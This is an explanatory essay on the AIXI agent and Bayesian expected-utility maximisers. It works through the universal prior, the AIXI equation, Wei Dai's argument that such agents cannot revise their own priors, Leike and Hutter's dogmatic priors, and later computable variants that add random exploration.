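# AIXI and Bayesian expected-utility maximisers: powerful agents with philosophical limits

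## What AIXI is and what it is said to lack

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no particular knowledge of its world, learns from what happens, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and followed this with a book in 2005. He combined decision theory, which studies how to choose when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which covers prediction when they are unknown. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculation that defines it. It serves instead as a limiting case, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence.

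In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2010) claimed that an agent could be highly intelligent and yet unable to do philosophy. Dai's example was a Bayesian expected-utility maximiser, meaning an agent that updates a prior by Bayes's rule and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. AIXI is one such agent. Hutter specified every part of it, so one can try to work out what it would do with a question that philosophers argue over.

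### Utility, priors and evidence

A utility is a number attached to an outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a ticket pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, and utility equals the payout, the ticket has an expected utility of 3. An expected-utility maximiser would choose the ticket over a sure payout of 2, but not over a sure payout of 4.

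The probabilities have to come from somewhere. Before any evidence arrives, the agent spreads probability over a set of hypotheses, and this starting distribution is its prior. When evidence $e$ comes in, Bayes's rule turns the prior probability $P(h)$ of each hypothesis into a posterior probability:

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(e\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

$P(e\mid h)$ is the probability of the evidence if $h$ is true. The denominator makes the posteriors add up to 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a coin has two heads and a 90% chance that it is fair. Three heads in a row have probability 1 if the coin has two heads and 1/8 if it is fair, so the posterior for two heads is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1125), or about 47%. More heads would raise it. But if the prior for two heads were 0, the numerator would be 0 too, and the posterior would stay at 0 however many heads came up.

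### From programs to a prior

The list of hypotheses is obvious for coins, but an agent that could be in any world needs a much longer one. Solomonoff proposed taking this list from the theory of computation.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. A task is computable if some Turing machine can do it, given enough time and tape. Everything an ordinary computer does is computable, but some tasks are not. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. He also showed that some machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. If we choose one universal machine as the reference machine, we can give every computable process a length, which is the number of bits in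 the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce it. A billion zeros have a very short program, while a billion coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of tosses itself.

In 1964 Solomonoff assigned probabilities to programs according to their length. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance that random bits fed to the reference machine spell out that program, which for a 3-bit program is 1/8. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The resulting distribution, called the universal prior, gives every computable environment some weight and gives most of the weight to simple ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis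 that fits the facts, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

The choice of reference machine matters because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The lengths differ by at most a constant, which is the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often ignore the constant for this reason, but that it may be a real problem in practice.

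### The equation, term by term

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) motivates AIXI by observing that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, since a program could search every line of play. It would not make driving a car or surviving in the wild trivial, because nobody has stated exactly what those problems are. AIXI is a proposal for stating them all in one form.

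The agent and its environment interact in a loop. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_k$. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Hutter models the agent and environment as two machines connected by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. Formally, an environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible percept, given the actions and percepts so far.

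If the agent knew that rule, it should follow the policy with the highest expected total reward. Hutter remarks that there is nothing new in this. He calls the known rule $\mu$ and this agent AIμ. His contribution was to replace $\mu$ with a mixture of all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. He calls the mixture $\xi$ (xi) and the resulting agent AIξ, or AIXI.

Written out in full, the action that AIXI takes in cycle $k$ is

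$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that, when run on the reference machine $U$ with the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input, output exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. Some of these percepts have already occurred, and the rest make up one possible future. AIXI learns by excluding programs that got any past percept wrong. The sum is proportional to the probability of that future given the actions, and the constant of proportionality is the same for every option, so it does not affect the choice.

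The square bracket holds the reward that the agent would collect in that future, from now until the end.

The alternating sums and maxima represent the agent's planning. Each sum over $o\,r$ averages over what the environment might do next, and each $\max$ picks the best action in reply. They alternate because the agent acts, sees the result, and then chooses its next action knowing that result. Hutter compares this with the way a chess program reasons about move and countermove. A chess program assumes the worst reply, however, while AIXI takes a weighted average over all replies. To evaluate the expression, one finds the best final action for every history that could lead to the last cycle, then works back one cycle at a time. The $\arg\max$ at the front then returns the action with the highest value.

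A sum over deterministic programs can still represent chance. A world with a fair coin corresponds to a family of programs, each with its own list of tosses written in. A list of $n$ tosses adds $n$ bits to a program and so divides its weight by $2^n$, but there are $2^n$ such lists, and together the programs behave like one random environment.

The number $m$ is the horizon, the cycle in which the agent's life ends. Hutter keeps it finite because the total reward might not converge as $m$ grows. The agent could instead run forever with later rewards discounted, but someone would have to choose the discount, and Genewein and colleagues say no choice is uniquely right. Hutter's early papers describe AIXI as parameter-free, which is true of the settings a programmer would normally tune for a particular task. Someone still has to choose the horizon, the reference machine and the sets of possible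 actions and percepts.

Rewards also need an upper bound. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that when the hypotheses include all computable functions and utility is unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof relies on some further assumptions, one of which he calls "not-so-plausible". Intuitively, each added bit halves a program's weight, but the payoff it can specify grows far faster than the weight shrinks, so the products of weight and payoff don't approach zero. Hutter assumes a finite set of possible percepts, so there is a largest reward and the problem doesn't arise.

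AIXI is incomputable because of Turing's halting problem. Calculating the exact weight of a possible future requires knowing which programs will ever print it, and some programs run forever without printing anything. A computer can produce better and better estimates of the weights, but it cannot in general determine how close an estimate is. Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to $l$ bits and gives each of them $t$ steps per cycle. Its running time is of the order $t\cdot2^l$, which is impractical for any $l$ of interest.

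### Two programs, two actions

In a toy example, suppose only two environments are possible, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 5-bit program. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by their sum, 5/32, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can go left or right.

| | Prior probability | "Left" pays | "Right" pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit environment | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5-bit environment | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

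With one cycle remaining, going left is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and going right is worth 0.5, so the agent goes left.

Suppose there is another cycle after this one, which does not change the opening move, and that going left returns a reward of 0. The 3-bit program predicted 1, so the evidence had probability 0 on that hypothesis. Bayes's rule gives the 5-bit environment a posterior of (0.2 × 1) / (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) = 1. Left is now worth 0 and right 0.5, so the agent goes right from then on. Going left the first time was still the correct choice on the information it had. The full AIXI would be slightly less certain afterwards, because its list includes a longer program on which left gives a reward of 1 every time except the first, and that program keeps a small share of the weight.

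The horizon can change what the agent does. If the program lengths are swapped, the environment where left gives a reward of 1 has the 5-bit program and a probability of only 0.2. An agent with one cycle remaining goes right, because 0.5 is more than the expected reward of 0.2 for going left. An agent with ten cycles remaining tries left first. With probability 0.2 it finds the good environment and collects 10, and with probability 0.8 it gets nothing in the first cycle and 0.5 in each of the other nine. Its expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, compared with 5 for going right throughout. The agent explores here without any added bonus for curiosity. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up by exploring, and stops when it does not.

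Suppose instead that the agent goes left and the reward is 0.7. Both programs assign this reward probability 0, so the numerator and denominator of each posterior are 0, and Bayes's rule gives 0/0, which is undefined. A person would conclude that the list of environments was wrong, but the toy agent has no step for drawing such a conclusion.

### Dai's claim

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai asks why people can do philosophy. Human beings went from having no concept of probability to expected value, subjective probability, Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and some then came to suspect that the latest of these ideas were mistaken or incomplete. Evolution could hardly have selected for this ability, since foragers had no use for it. The ability would be less puzzling if every intelligent mind had it, but Dai writes that an agent with a universal prior "would not be able to realize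 that the prior is wrong", nor see that Bayesian updating is a mistake in some situations. He offers three guesses about why people differ from such agents, without claiming to know which is right. Philosophical ability may be nearly universal among possible minds, with utility maximisers as a rare exception; it may be a by-product of selection for something else; or people may simply have been lucky.

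Philosophical ability here means the ability to notice and repair faults in one's own concepts, prior or decision rule, and to answer questions that have no agreed method. Dai claims that the maximiser's universal prior and updating rule are likely to be faulty and, less tentatively, that the agent could not find this out. Readers disputed both claims. One commenter under the post held that updating is always right and that the only open question is how to approximate it on a real computer, in which case the agent has no fault to miss. The same commenter asked what it could mean to realise that a prior is wrong, when the prior itself determines how the agent's beliefs change. Another reader answered that a prior is wrong if it gives zero weight to the way the world actually is.

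The equation makes it easy to see why Dai thought as he did. Between cycle 1 and cycle 1,000,000, only the history changes. The reference machine, the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$, the sum of rewards and the order of the maxima and averages all stay the same. Percepts can only rule out programs that are inconsistent with the history. They cannot change the prior, the update rule or the goal. Hutter counts the completeness of this definition among AIXI's merits, since ordinary Bayesian statistics leaves the prior for someone to choose. Dai's complaint is about the same property, because a statistician who gets absurd results can choose a different prior and AIXI cannot.

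Suppose AIXI's camera shows it a page arguing that the universal prior is mistaken. AIXI treats the page like any other percept and discards the programs that did not predict those marks. It may learn a good deal about who writes such pages and what they tend to do next. If a philosopher controlled the reward and rewarded good papers on the foundations of probability, AIXI would presumably learn to write them, since Hutter expects it to master any task that can be learned. So the claim has to be that the argument on the page, however good, never changes the weights AIXI uses for its own predictions and choices, rather than that AIXI could not produce philosophy.

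It is hard to repair this by adding a "none of the above" hypothesis, as a commenter under Dai's post explains. Bayes's rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something I haven't thought of" does not give any evidence a definite probability. The rule also divides by the total, so the posterior reflects only how the hypotheses compare with each other. If they all predict badly, the least bad one ends up with a high posterior, and nothing in the posterior shows that anything is wrong. In the toy example the failure was visible as 0/0, but this never happens in AIXI, because for any finite history some program prints exactly that history, if only by quoting it.

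The deeper of two serious replies asks in what sense the maximiser is wrong at all. If an agent keeps losing money on certain bets, perhaps making money was never its goal. Another commenter answered that this defence works for goals but not for beliefs, since an agent that loses because it predicted wrongly has made an error by its own standard. That seems right for AIXI, whose choices depend on its predictions, because false predictions reduce the reward it is built to maximise.

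Dai himself gave the other reply a year earlier, in the mailing-list thread *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009). He asked whether a Bayesian agent could acquire a better prior. He first thought not, because a Bayesian "isn't supposed to change his prior". But such an agent might build an external device that computes what it cannot, and then perhaps agent and device together would amount to a larger agent with a different prior. He left the matter open. The suggestion shows a gap in the argument from structure, since an agent following a fixed equation can still build something that the equation does not describe. AIXI would not necessarily build the device, though, because it would evaluate the project by expected reward under its existing prior. If that prior gives no weight to the worlds in which the device would help, AIXI would expect no benefit from building it.

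### Three ways of failing to resolve a question

"AIXI cannot resolve this" can mean several things, and arguments about AIXI go wrong when they slide from one to another.

It can mean that AIXI cannot *represent* the question, because one of the possible answers corresponds to nothing in the hypothesis class, the set of environments to which the prior gives any weight. The toy agent's class, for example, contained no world where left yields 0.7. Evidence can't fix this, because Bayes's rule only redistributes weight among hypotheses that already have some.

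It can mean that AIXI has no *evidence* that bears on the question. Suppose a 3-bit program and a 5-bit program differ in their inner workings but print the same percepts, whatever the agent does. Every percept has the same probability on both, so the odds between them stay at 4 to 1 forever. Those odds reflect only program length on the reference machine. A human with the same percepts would be stuck too, unless people can settle questions by some means other than prediction, which is disputed.

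It can also mean that AIXI has no *reason* to ask. AIXI investigates a question only when the answer might lead it to an action with a higher expected reward. Many questions fail that test for practical reasons, but questions about what one ought to value or how one ought to decide fail it in principle, because AIXI's equation takes the answers as given. Dai says of both rationality and morality that a utility maximiser would not try to answer such questions, or be persuaded by any answers that people came up with. Rewarding AIXI for correct answers would give it a reason, but whoever gives the reward must be able to recognise a correct answer, and there is no agreed way to do that for open questions in philosophy.

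## How well AIXI performs, and how a bad prior can ruin it

The argument that AIXI is powerful begins with prediction. Without its actions, AIXI is Solomonoff's predictor, which reads a sequence of symbols and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. A short proof shows that no computable predictor can beat it by more than a fixed amount, however long the sequence runs.

### The dominance bound

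Log loss is a standard way to score such forecasts. A predictor that gave probability $p$ to the symbol that appeared loses $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a forecast of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, a forecast of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits, and certainty in the right symbol gives a loss of 0 bits. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total loss on a sequence $x_{1:n}$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability the predictor gave the whole sequence.

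The universal predictor $\xi$ is a weighted sum over all computable predictors $\rho$, where $\ell(\rho)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\rho$:

$$\xi(x_{1:n})=\sum_{\rho}2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(x_{1:n})$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Theorists call this dominance:

$$\xi(x_{1:n})\;\ge\;2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(x_{1:n})$$

Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives the bound on the loss:

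$$-\log_2\xi(x_{1:n})\;\le\;-\log_2\rho(x_{1:n})+\ell(\rho)$$

(The AIXI equation sums over deterministic programs instead of probabilistic predictors. The two versions agree up to a constant factor, which adds a constant to the bound.)

Suppose a predictor $\rho$ has a 50-bit program and assigns probability 0.9 to each symbol that occurs in a binary string. Over 100 symbols, $\rho$ loses about 15 bits, so the universal predictor loses at most 65, while a predictor that always assigns probability 0.5 loses 100. Over 10,000 symbols, the losses are 1,520, at most 1,570, and 10,000. The universal predictor loses at most 50 bits more than $\rho$, however long the string is. The proof doesn't assume that $\rho$ predicts well or that the string came from a computable source.

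Suppose human beings are computable, meaning that some program would reproduce what a given scientist says in response to any series of observations. A scientist who gives a probability before each observation is then one of the predictors $\rho$ in the sum, so the universal predictor's total loss exceeds the scientist's by at most the length of that program. The same holds for a research institute, or for a scientist who has read Dai's post, given up the universal prior and found a better one. If the better prior leads to better forecasts, the universal predictor's forecasts catch up, and its total extra loss stays within a fixed bound. Whatever philosophical ability AIXI lacks, its predictions can't fall behind a computable person's by an ever-growing amount.

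The fixed extra loss may be enormous, though. If the program for the scientist is a billion bits long, the bound allows a billion bits of extra loss. The universal predictor would lose that much by giving even odds on a billion yes-or-no questions that the scientist answered correctly and with certainty. Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison would either be with another learning algorithm or give AIXI the other system's training data first. A universal predictor that starts with no data should therefore be compared with a newborn rather than a trained scientist.

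### What changes when the agent acts

Most of the guarantees that the dominance bound seems to provide fail for an agent that sees only the results of the actions it takes. A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained, whatever the forecast was, but someone who turns down a job never finds out what it would have been like.

Part of the guarantee survives, because for any fixed policy the mixture still gives each history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues use this in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) to show that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth along the path the agent takes. AIXI therefore learns how much reward its own policy will bring, but not necessarily how much any other policy would have brought.

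The earlier toy world, where right always pays 0.5 and left pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, shows how this goes wrong. Let $p$ be the prior probability that left is good. With ten cycles remaining, the agent tries left only if $10p+4.5(1-p) > 5$, or $p > 1/11$. If $p$ is lower, it goes right and receives 0.5. Going right pays 0.5 in both environments, so $p$ doesn't change, and with nine cycles remaining the agent has even less reason to try left. It predicts every reward correctly, but if left is good, it collects only half of what it could have had.

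Hutter and others proved several theorems about how well AIXI acts despite this. In these theorems, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The best known is about a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

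$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,V^\pi_\nu$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of $\nu$. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, because its equation maximises this average, so the result is only as meaningful as the weights. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Another agent may do better in some environments, but its weighted losses in others must be at least as large as its weighted gains.

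Hutter also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

A third theorem describes AIXI as self-optimising. Suppose that, as a history grows, it contains enough information for some policy to act optimally from then on, whichever environment in the agent's class produced it. Then AIXI will also act optimally from then on, even if another agent's actions generated the history. The theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXI's own actions will produce such a history. It applies to some restricted classes, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, where every situation can recur and no mistake is permanent. It does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy meets its condition there.

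### The dogmatic prior

For prediction, the choice of reference machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that nothing similar holds for AIXI. Their main tool is a prior they call dogmatic.

Take any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, such as "always go right". Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. From the first departure onwards, $\nu$ pays a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. Now pick a small number $\varepsilon$ and form a new mixture:

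$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture is still universal, since every environment that had some weight in $\xi$ keeps a fraction of that weight. It is the universal prior on a suitable reference machine.

The two parts start with relative weights of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$, or about 99% and 1% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts give every percept the same probability, so Bayes's rule doesn't change the weights. However long it has followed $\pi$, the agent therefore expects a departure to bring zero reward forever with probability 0.99. Even if the departure earned the maximum reward under $\xi$, its expected value would be only about 0.0099. The expected value of following $\pi$ is whatever $\xi$ predicts that $\pi$ will earn, so AIXI keeps following $\pi$ as long as that is more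 than 0.01.

Suppose that in the true environment going right gives a reward of 0.02, going left gives a reward of 1, and there is no hell. AIXI goes right forever, provided that its estimate for going right never falls below 0.01. This happens even though the true environment is in its hypothesis class. A single step to the left would refute $\nu$, which gives probability 0 to any reward above 0 after such a step. AIXI never takes that step because it expects to do much worse by going left.

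The fault is in AIXI's odds, which rest on no evidence, only on how the reference machine happens to code its programs. Given those odds, the choice is arguably right, since a person who was 99% sure that an experiment would bring permanent ruin would be sensible to leave it alone. This gives Dai's complaint a concrete case, in which AIXI's prior is bad by the standard of the reward that AIXI exists to maximise.

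The same prior does almost no harm to a predictor, though it may cause the agent to lose almost all the reward it could have earned. The new mixture gives every sequence at least 1/200 of the probability that $\xi$ gave it, so by the dominance argument it adds less than 8 bits to the predictor's total log loss over any length of time.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogma in favour of a policy that gets every third bit right leaves it with an average reward of 1/3, which is worse than guessing. In another example, a bandit problem where an agent chooses repeatedly among several slot machines, AIXI can stay forever on any machine that gives some reward. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem because it is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Other Bayesian agents are also vulnerable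 if someone can reweight their priors freely, although ergodic Markov decision processes with an unbounded horizon are an exception.

The problem also arises in smaller hypothesis classes that do not contain the mixture, even though $\nu$ works by copying the entire mixture. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) shows this by adding weight, for each environment in the class, to a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ and sends the agent to hell otherwise.

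Leike and Hutter also built an indifference prior for an AIXI that runs for $m$ cycles and has two possible actions. On their machine, every program starts with a key of $m$ bits, and the machine switches the agent's action to the other one in each cycle where the key has a 1. All keys have equal weight, so each action is as likely to be switched as not. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

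### What is left of the optimality theorems

These priors make the Legg–Hutter measure depend on the choice of machine. If we score agents on one machine and run AIXI on a dogmatic one, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, because the dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that does badly almost everywhere. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

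AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal machine defines its prior, but this doesn't set it apart from other agents. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even one that always presses the same button. Suppose policy B does better than policy A in some environment. Then there is a history after which the two choose different actions. Another environment produces exactly this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A does better than B there, so B does not do at least as well as A in every environment. This second environment is computable even if A is not, since its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. It is also simple enough to belong to much smaller classes, so shrinking the class doesn't help much.

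Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or subjective. That goes a little far if it suggests that AIXI's top score is meaningless, because on any fixed machine AIXI maximises expected reward under the beliefs that machine gives it. But the theorems don't show that those beliefs are sensible, which we would also need to know to conclude that AIXI is powerful in the actual world.

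### Repairing AIXI with random exploration

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau showed in papers of 2010 and 2013 that it does not. Leike and Hutter attribute this failure to discounting. An agent that discounts future reward has to start collecting reward early, before it knows much, so it relies on its prior, explores too little and keeps the prior's biases.

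A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected reward and the best it could get from its current position shrinks to zero over time. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can do this in all computable environments. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the result even rules out a guarantee that the gap will eventually stay below any bound smaller than 1/4. Roughly, a deterministic agent may never look where the best rewards are, but an agent that sometimes acts at random eventually looks everywhere. Later agents with random exploration have achieved strong asymptotic optimality. Leike and Hutter's list of optimality notions describes it as impossible, which is true only for deterministic policies.

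Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proposed one such repair in 2016, using Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its posterior, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Then it updates its posterior and draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred comes from the part of the mixture that doesn't specially punish departures. Eventually the agent draws an environment from this part in which going left is the best action. It goes left and receives a reward of 1, and the probability of $\nu$ drops to 0. Catt and colleagues describe the resulting agent as asymptotically optimal in expectation, a slightly weaker form of the guarantee.

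AIXI would never adopt this repair itself. Under $\xi'$, following $\pi$ is the uniquely best action, so AIXI expects to lose reward by trying other actions at random. A designer who distrusts the prior has to make it explore beyond what the prior recommends.

A designer may regret building an asymptotically optimal agent. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent stuck in hell, an inescapable state with no reward, counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent with this kind of guarantee must sometimes take actions that it has good reason to consider extremely dangerous. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents meeting the strongest criteria for asymptotic optimality die with certainty. If hell is real, the dogmatic AIXI is the one that stays out of it. Making agents cautious on purpose is a serious design problem.

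### Is there a natural reference machine?

The obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter say that their machines should be considered unnatural. On an ordinary, simple machine, for each program that punishes every departure from "always go right", there are others of about the same length that reward it, and their effects roughly cancel. A dogmatic prior would arise only if someone deliberately upset this balance, or through extraordinary bad luck. This objection seems right to me as far as it goes, and it explains why nobody treats the theorem as a prediction about what a sensibly built AIXI would do.

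The difficulty is to say what "natural" means without relying on someone's judgement.

Hutter suggested in 2005 that the chosen machine should have a short interpreter on some reference machine, and one can also require the reverse. Leike and Hutter worked out both lengths for the dogmatic machine. An interpreter that runs the original machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ bits, or 7 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The length of the reverse interpreter depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the original machine and the policy $\pi$. "Do nothing" has a very short description, so a dogma in its favour would pass all but the strictest test. The test also presupposes a natural reference machine, which is what it was meant to define.

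In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify the natural universal machines without choosing one as a starting point. He considered how readily each machine simulates the others, given the lengths of the interpreters, and looked for a stable distribution over machines based on this, but no such distribution exists.

In 2013, Legg and Joel Veness proposed another condition, symmetry, with a prior under which random actions score exactly 1/2. Such a prior gives each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. The dogmatic prior above fails this condition because random actions soon lead to hell. But a symmetric prior can still be dogmatic. For example, the threat could apply only in worlds where the first reward is high. In the mirror-image worlds, the first reward is low and leaving $\pi$ brings a reward of 1 forever. Random actions then score 1/2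 overall, but an agent whose first reward is high is as dogmatic as before.

AIXI can't settle the question either. $\nu$ has one of the shortest programs on the dogmatic machine, so by AIXI's own measure the threat of hell is about as simple as a hypothesis can be. Reading more wouldn't help, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1, because anything AIXI reads while it follows $\pi$, including Leike and Hutter's paper, has the same probability under $\nu$ as under $\xi$.

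Every proposed criterion for choosing a universal machine either fails or depends on a choice that someone outside the agent makes. People may be in a similar position, since they too start with a sense of simplicity they did not choose, and nobody has shown that theirs is the natural one. But they can at least compare several machines and reject one because of what it would make an agent do, as Leike and Hutter did.

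### Computable relatives

Researchers have nevertheless built programs based on AIXI. The best-known early one is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with context-tree weighting, an efficient way to average over models that predict the next symbol from the most recent ones. Instead of summing over all futures, it samples some of them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go.

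Catt and colleagues compared it with a relative of their own design. Their theoretical agent, Self-AIXI, doesn't plan many steps ahead. It keeps a second mixture, over policies, with which it predicts its own future actions, and then picks the action with the highest estimated value given that it will go on behaving as predicted. Each choice slightly improves on the predicted policy, the improvement becomes part of the history, and the next prediction takes it into account. Approximate versions of both agents played five small games for 10,000 steps each, with these average rewards per step over the last 2,000:

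| Game | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues report no significant difference in the first two games and a clear advantage for self-prediction in the other three. Each agent played each game only once, so the sizes of the gaps aren't very reliable, and the older agent can also reach optimal play with more data and computing time. Even in these tiny worlds, the experimenters added random exploration, which AIXI's equation doesn't contain. Both agents acted at random with a probability that started at 20% and fell toward zero, or roughly 200 random moves per game.

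The theory behind Self-AIXI also needed occasional random actions. Catt and colleagues proved that its performance converges to AIXI's if the agent is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that it doesn't fall much further short of optimal on paths it doesn't take than on those it does. They conjectured that this assumption holds outside exotic cases. Kim and Lee, following a criticism by Cole Wyeth, call such assumptions unjustified. They let Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time and prove, without the assumption, that it comes within a chosen margin of optimal.

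Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action, given its history, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability it picks one at random. Kim and Lee prove that its shortfall eventually stays within any margin $\varepsilon$ that the designer chooses, which no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee for small margins. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a rate of one random action in 10,000 is low enough to satisfy their theorem. The proof also requires the agent's hypotheses to include a correct account of the rewards that its own behaviour will bring. In the general case, they meet this requirement with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Unlike AIXI, AIQI isn't self-optimising,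 so it may draw the wrong conclusions from a history that another agent produced.

*From AGI to ASI* places human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum of Legg–Hutter scores, with AIXI as the upper limit that computable systems approach. Genewein and colleagues say they don't mean the score literally, and that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine.

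Leike and Hutter qualify this upper bound but do not refute it. When a given reference machine defines the score, no agent scores higher than the AIXI that uses that machine, but an AIXI that uses another machine may score close to the minimum. Genewein and colleagues treat the choice of machine as a way to favour the worlds we care about. In practice, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. That would replace an arbitrary prior with one shaped by experience, though someone would still have to decide which sources are interesting.

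An agent can also score close to the maximum without anything that resembles reasoning, such as holding beliefs or comparing hypotheses. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, and their proof uses a lookup table that stores AIXI's actions for the first $k$ cycles and then repeats a single action forever. If $k$ is large enough, discounting makes later rewards count for almost nothing.

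## A box that answers the halting problem

The universal prior leaves out some worlds, even on a reference machine that everybody accepts as natural. Dai (2005) described one such world in a story in *is induction unformalizable?*. An advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and offers to sell black boxes that work as halting oracles, which correctly report whether any given program ever stops. A box takes one question an hour, and buyers may not open it. The aliens provide a free sample, and scientists test it in every way they can think of without finding a mistake. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses the universal prior, so it assigns zero probability to a halting oracle and concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

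Turing proved that no program can do what the box appears to do, so AIXI's hypothesis class contains no halting oracles, and no evidence can add one. Dai argued that enough evidence would convince people that the box is a halting oracle, so the universal prior doesn't fully capture what we mean by induction.

A reader of *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* asked why, apart from intuition, we should think that the people in this story would be right and the prior wrong. Testing the box doesn't settle the matter. Running a program until it stops confirms a "yes", but no amount of waiting confirms a "no", because the program may still stop later. A proof can sometimes confirm a "no", but proofs soon become hard to find. A commenter under Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) points to the search for the longest-running small programs. That search has only reached Turing machines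 with about six states (rows in the table of rules), and it has already turned up machines whose halting depends on notoriously hard unsolved problems.

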